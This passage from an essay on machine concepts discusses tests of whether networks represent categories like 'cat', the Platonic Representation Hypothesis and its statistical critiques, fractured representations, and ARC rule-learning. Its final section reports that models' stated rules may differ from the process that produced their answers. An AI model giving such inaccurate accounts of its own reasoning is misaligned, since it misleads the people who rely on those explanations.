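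The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. A person with an unsteady hand may smudge a drawing of a bed without thinking that beds are smudged. And if the generator draws better beds with the faulty units turned off, its representation of beds doesn't depend on those units. Boge's evidence from classifiers is more persuasive. Networks trained to resist one kind of adversarial example still failed on others, such as images with simulated snow or fog, and heavier snow didn't consistently cause more errors. If the snow merely obscured an object that the network could otherwise recognise, errors should increase as the snow gets heavier.

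### An observation that would separate the two views

Buckner and Boge disagree less than their different terms suggest. Buckner claims only that networks form general representations of categories. He sets aside concepts in the demanding sense, which people share and can apply correctly or incorrectly. A classifier could therefore have a tolerant representation of cats that is also a proxy in Boge's sense. The remaining dispute is whether the representation would still work if the task changed.

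One failure wouldn't settle whether a network has a concept, because people also have partial concepts, as when a child can add positive numbers but not negative ones. A better test could be modeled on a pattern Boge mentions in people with Alzheimer's disease. Those who fail on an item in one task, such as naming it, tend to fail on the same item when they have to define it or match it to a word, which suggests that the tasks draw on the same knowledge.

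A researcher could look for the same pattern in a model that can label, point and describe. She would find the group of units the model needs to label pictures in which the tail matters, then switch them off. If the model also becomes unable to point to a monkey's tail, describe a cat's tail and detect that a cat has two tails, the same representation serves all these tasks. If only the labelling gets worse, the group was a proxy for a tail in one kind of task. Switching off an equally important group for ears would show whether the damage was specific to tails.

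She could also try to add to the concept instead of removing it. Boge holds that a concept can grow by linking to other concepts, as a biology student's idea of epigenetics does during a course. If a model has a concept of *cat* and learns from a few examples that some cats are hairless, it should adjust related judgements too, for instance by no longer treating fur as necessary when it describes or draws a cat. A model with a proxy might learn the new label and change nothing else.

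The evidence so far is only suggestive. Question-answering models were much worse than DINOv2 at matching marked parts between photographs, so knowledge of parts isn't equally available for every task. Ro, Choi and Kim measured how removing latents affected performance on three tasks, but they removed thousands at a time. Boge himself expects it to become easier to defend crediting networks with concepts as networks learn from several kinds of input.

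### Whether good learners converge

If networks trained in different ways learned the same abstractions, those abstractions would more likely come from the world than from any particular eye or training set. That would count against Hill's view that the features people find obvious depend on their senses and culture. Freiesleben notes that if networks developed the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people also acquire theirs by solving prediction problems, rather than through an innate ability to find the world's natural categories, which the philosopher W. V. Quine believed people have.

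John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed one version of this idea as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far from it, whether in space, in time or along a chain of causes. From across the street, you can see that an animal is a cat and that it is running, but not how each of its hairs lies. Wentworth claims that only a small summary of the details remains relevant at a distance, and that many kinds of learner will come to use roughly the same summaries. The hypothesis gives more reason to expect learners to share the concept *cat* than the concept *whisker*, because a single whisker affects little beyond the cat.

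In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related argument that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a network that models either of them well should recover some of what produced both.

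Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking whether both represent the same items as similar. For each photograph, they list its nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If six of a cat photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same, the overlap is 0.6. The score is the average overlap across all photographs. To compare a vision network with a language model, they give the photographs to the vision network and the captions to the language model.

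Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. Vision and language models were also more similar to each other when either was better. CLIP, which learns from images with text, was the most similar to language models, but became less so after further training on ImageNet labels. This suggests that training a network to sort photographs into fixed classes can make it less similar to language models.

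Agreement between a vision network and a language model is better evidence of tolerance than agreement between two vision networks, which may both rely on the same visual details, such as fur. If a model trained only on text, without any images, groups captions the way a vision network groups photographs, both groupings must reflect something that captions and photographs share, such as the kind of thing shown.

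Huh and colleagues suggest that networks' representations converge because fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. A network that only separates cats from dogs could use fur or faces. If it also has to recognise line drawings and reject cushions in imitation cat fur, fur alone no longer works. They acknowledge that convergence may have limits, because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, reveals shape but not colour.

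Some of the convergence is also less surprising than the name suggests. In an older experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, so the networks agreed most on features like edges, which few people doubt they learn, and less in the later layers, where one would look for ears and tails.

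### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike just because they are larger. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once. Its chance level rises with *d/n*, the number of values describing each item divided by the number of items. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their comparison, so chance alone gave wider networks higher scores. The chance level of the neighbour measure doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

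Another problem is that deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two networks with 12 layers each have 144 chances, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that photographs no longer go with their own captions, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. The score that only 5% of these comparisons exceed becomes the new zero:

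calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They present the result as a lack of evidence for broader convergence, not as proof that there is none.

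Other researchers have disputed this reading. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so broader convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a difference between their results may not reflect a difference between local and global agreement.

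The hypothesis also needs a definition of "the same". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the answer can become trivial if the definition is too loose. Suppose two networks each describe 100 photographs with 768 numbers, and any weighted mixing of the numbers is allowed. Some mixture will then almost always turn one network's descriptions exactly into the other's, even if the networks have nothing in common. If the definition instead requires the distances between descriptions to be identical, networks of different designs will generally fail it.

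Networks can also look alike because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less similar. The study covers only language models, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. They still show why high similarity scores, like sparse autoencoder results, need to be compared with results from untrained networks.

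Researchers who accept the convergence disagree about its cause. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but sees no good reason to suppose there is a Platonic reality behind them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and recommends studying what representations do in a task. This recommendation is close to Freiesleben's condition that removing a representation should change the prediction.

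None of these measurements shows that networks share features such as whiskers. Two networks can both place a cat next to a lynx, one because the animals' faces are alike and the other because their coats are. Similarly, agreement on the odd-one-out choices in the previous section doesn't show that the choices were made for the same reasons.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that representations improve just because networks get bigger and more accurate. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured* representations, in which a network stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several partly redundant pieces. These pieces also tend to become *entangled* with other knowledge, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

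A fractured representation of tails might have separate, unconnected detectors for striped tails, black tails and tails against grass. If the detector for black tails were entangled with one for ropes, training the network to recognise ropes better could make it worse at recognising black cats. Tests on ordinary photographs might not reveal either problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis, makes the more general point that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data and still give different results when somebody intervenes.

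Some findings from earlier sections fit this description. One AlexNet unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, and sparse autoencoders can split a concept between several latents. But units with mixed responses aren't enough to show harmful entanglement, because superposition of the kind found in InceptionV1 may let a network use fewer units without disrupting later layers. When an autoencoder splits a concept, the split may also come from the autoencoder rather than the vision network.

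Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence, but the results so far are mixed. When Klotz and colleagues edited one attribute of a bird, latents for other attributes sometimes switched too, but the tail-feather latent that Gu and colleagues strengthened seemed to control only one property of one part.

Networks could converge as Huh and colleagues describe and still be fractured. Their measure depends on the similarities between items, which stay the same when a layer is rotated, even though the rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of the original units. Two networks can therefore agree on which items are most similar while one has a unit that responds only to tails and the other represents tails across hundreds of units. A high score doesn't show how a network has organised its knowledge, which is what concerns Kumar and colleagues.

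### Applying a rule to unfamiliar cases

ARC puzzles, from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, test rule use more directly than photographs of cats do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original version, ARC-AGI-1.

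A model can solve a grid puzzle with a rule other than the intended one. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve puzzles built around simple ideas, such as inside and outside, and to state the rule they used. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. For example, a rule about the numbers that encode the colours can give the right grid without referring to any object in it. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply. The models still stated the intended rule in a substantial share of cases, but often failed to apply it correctly.
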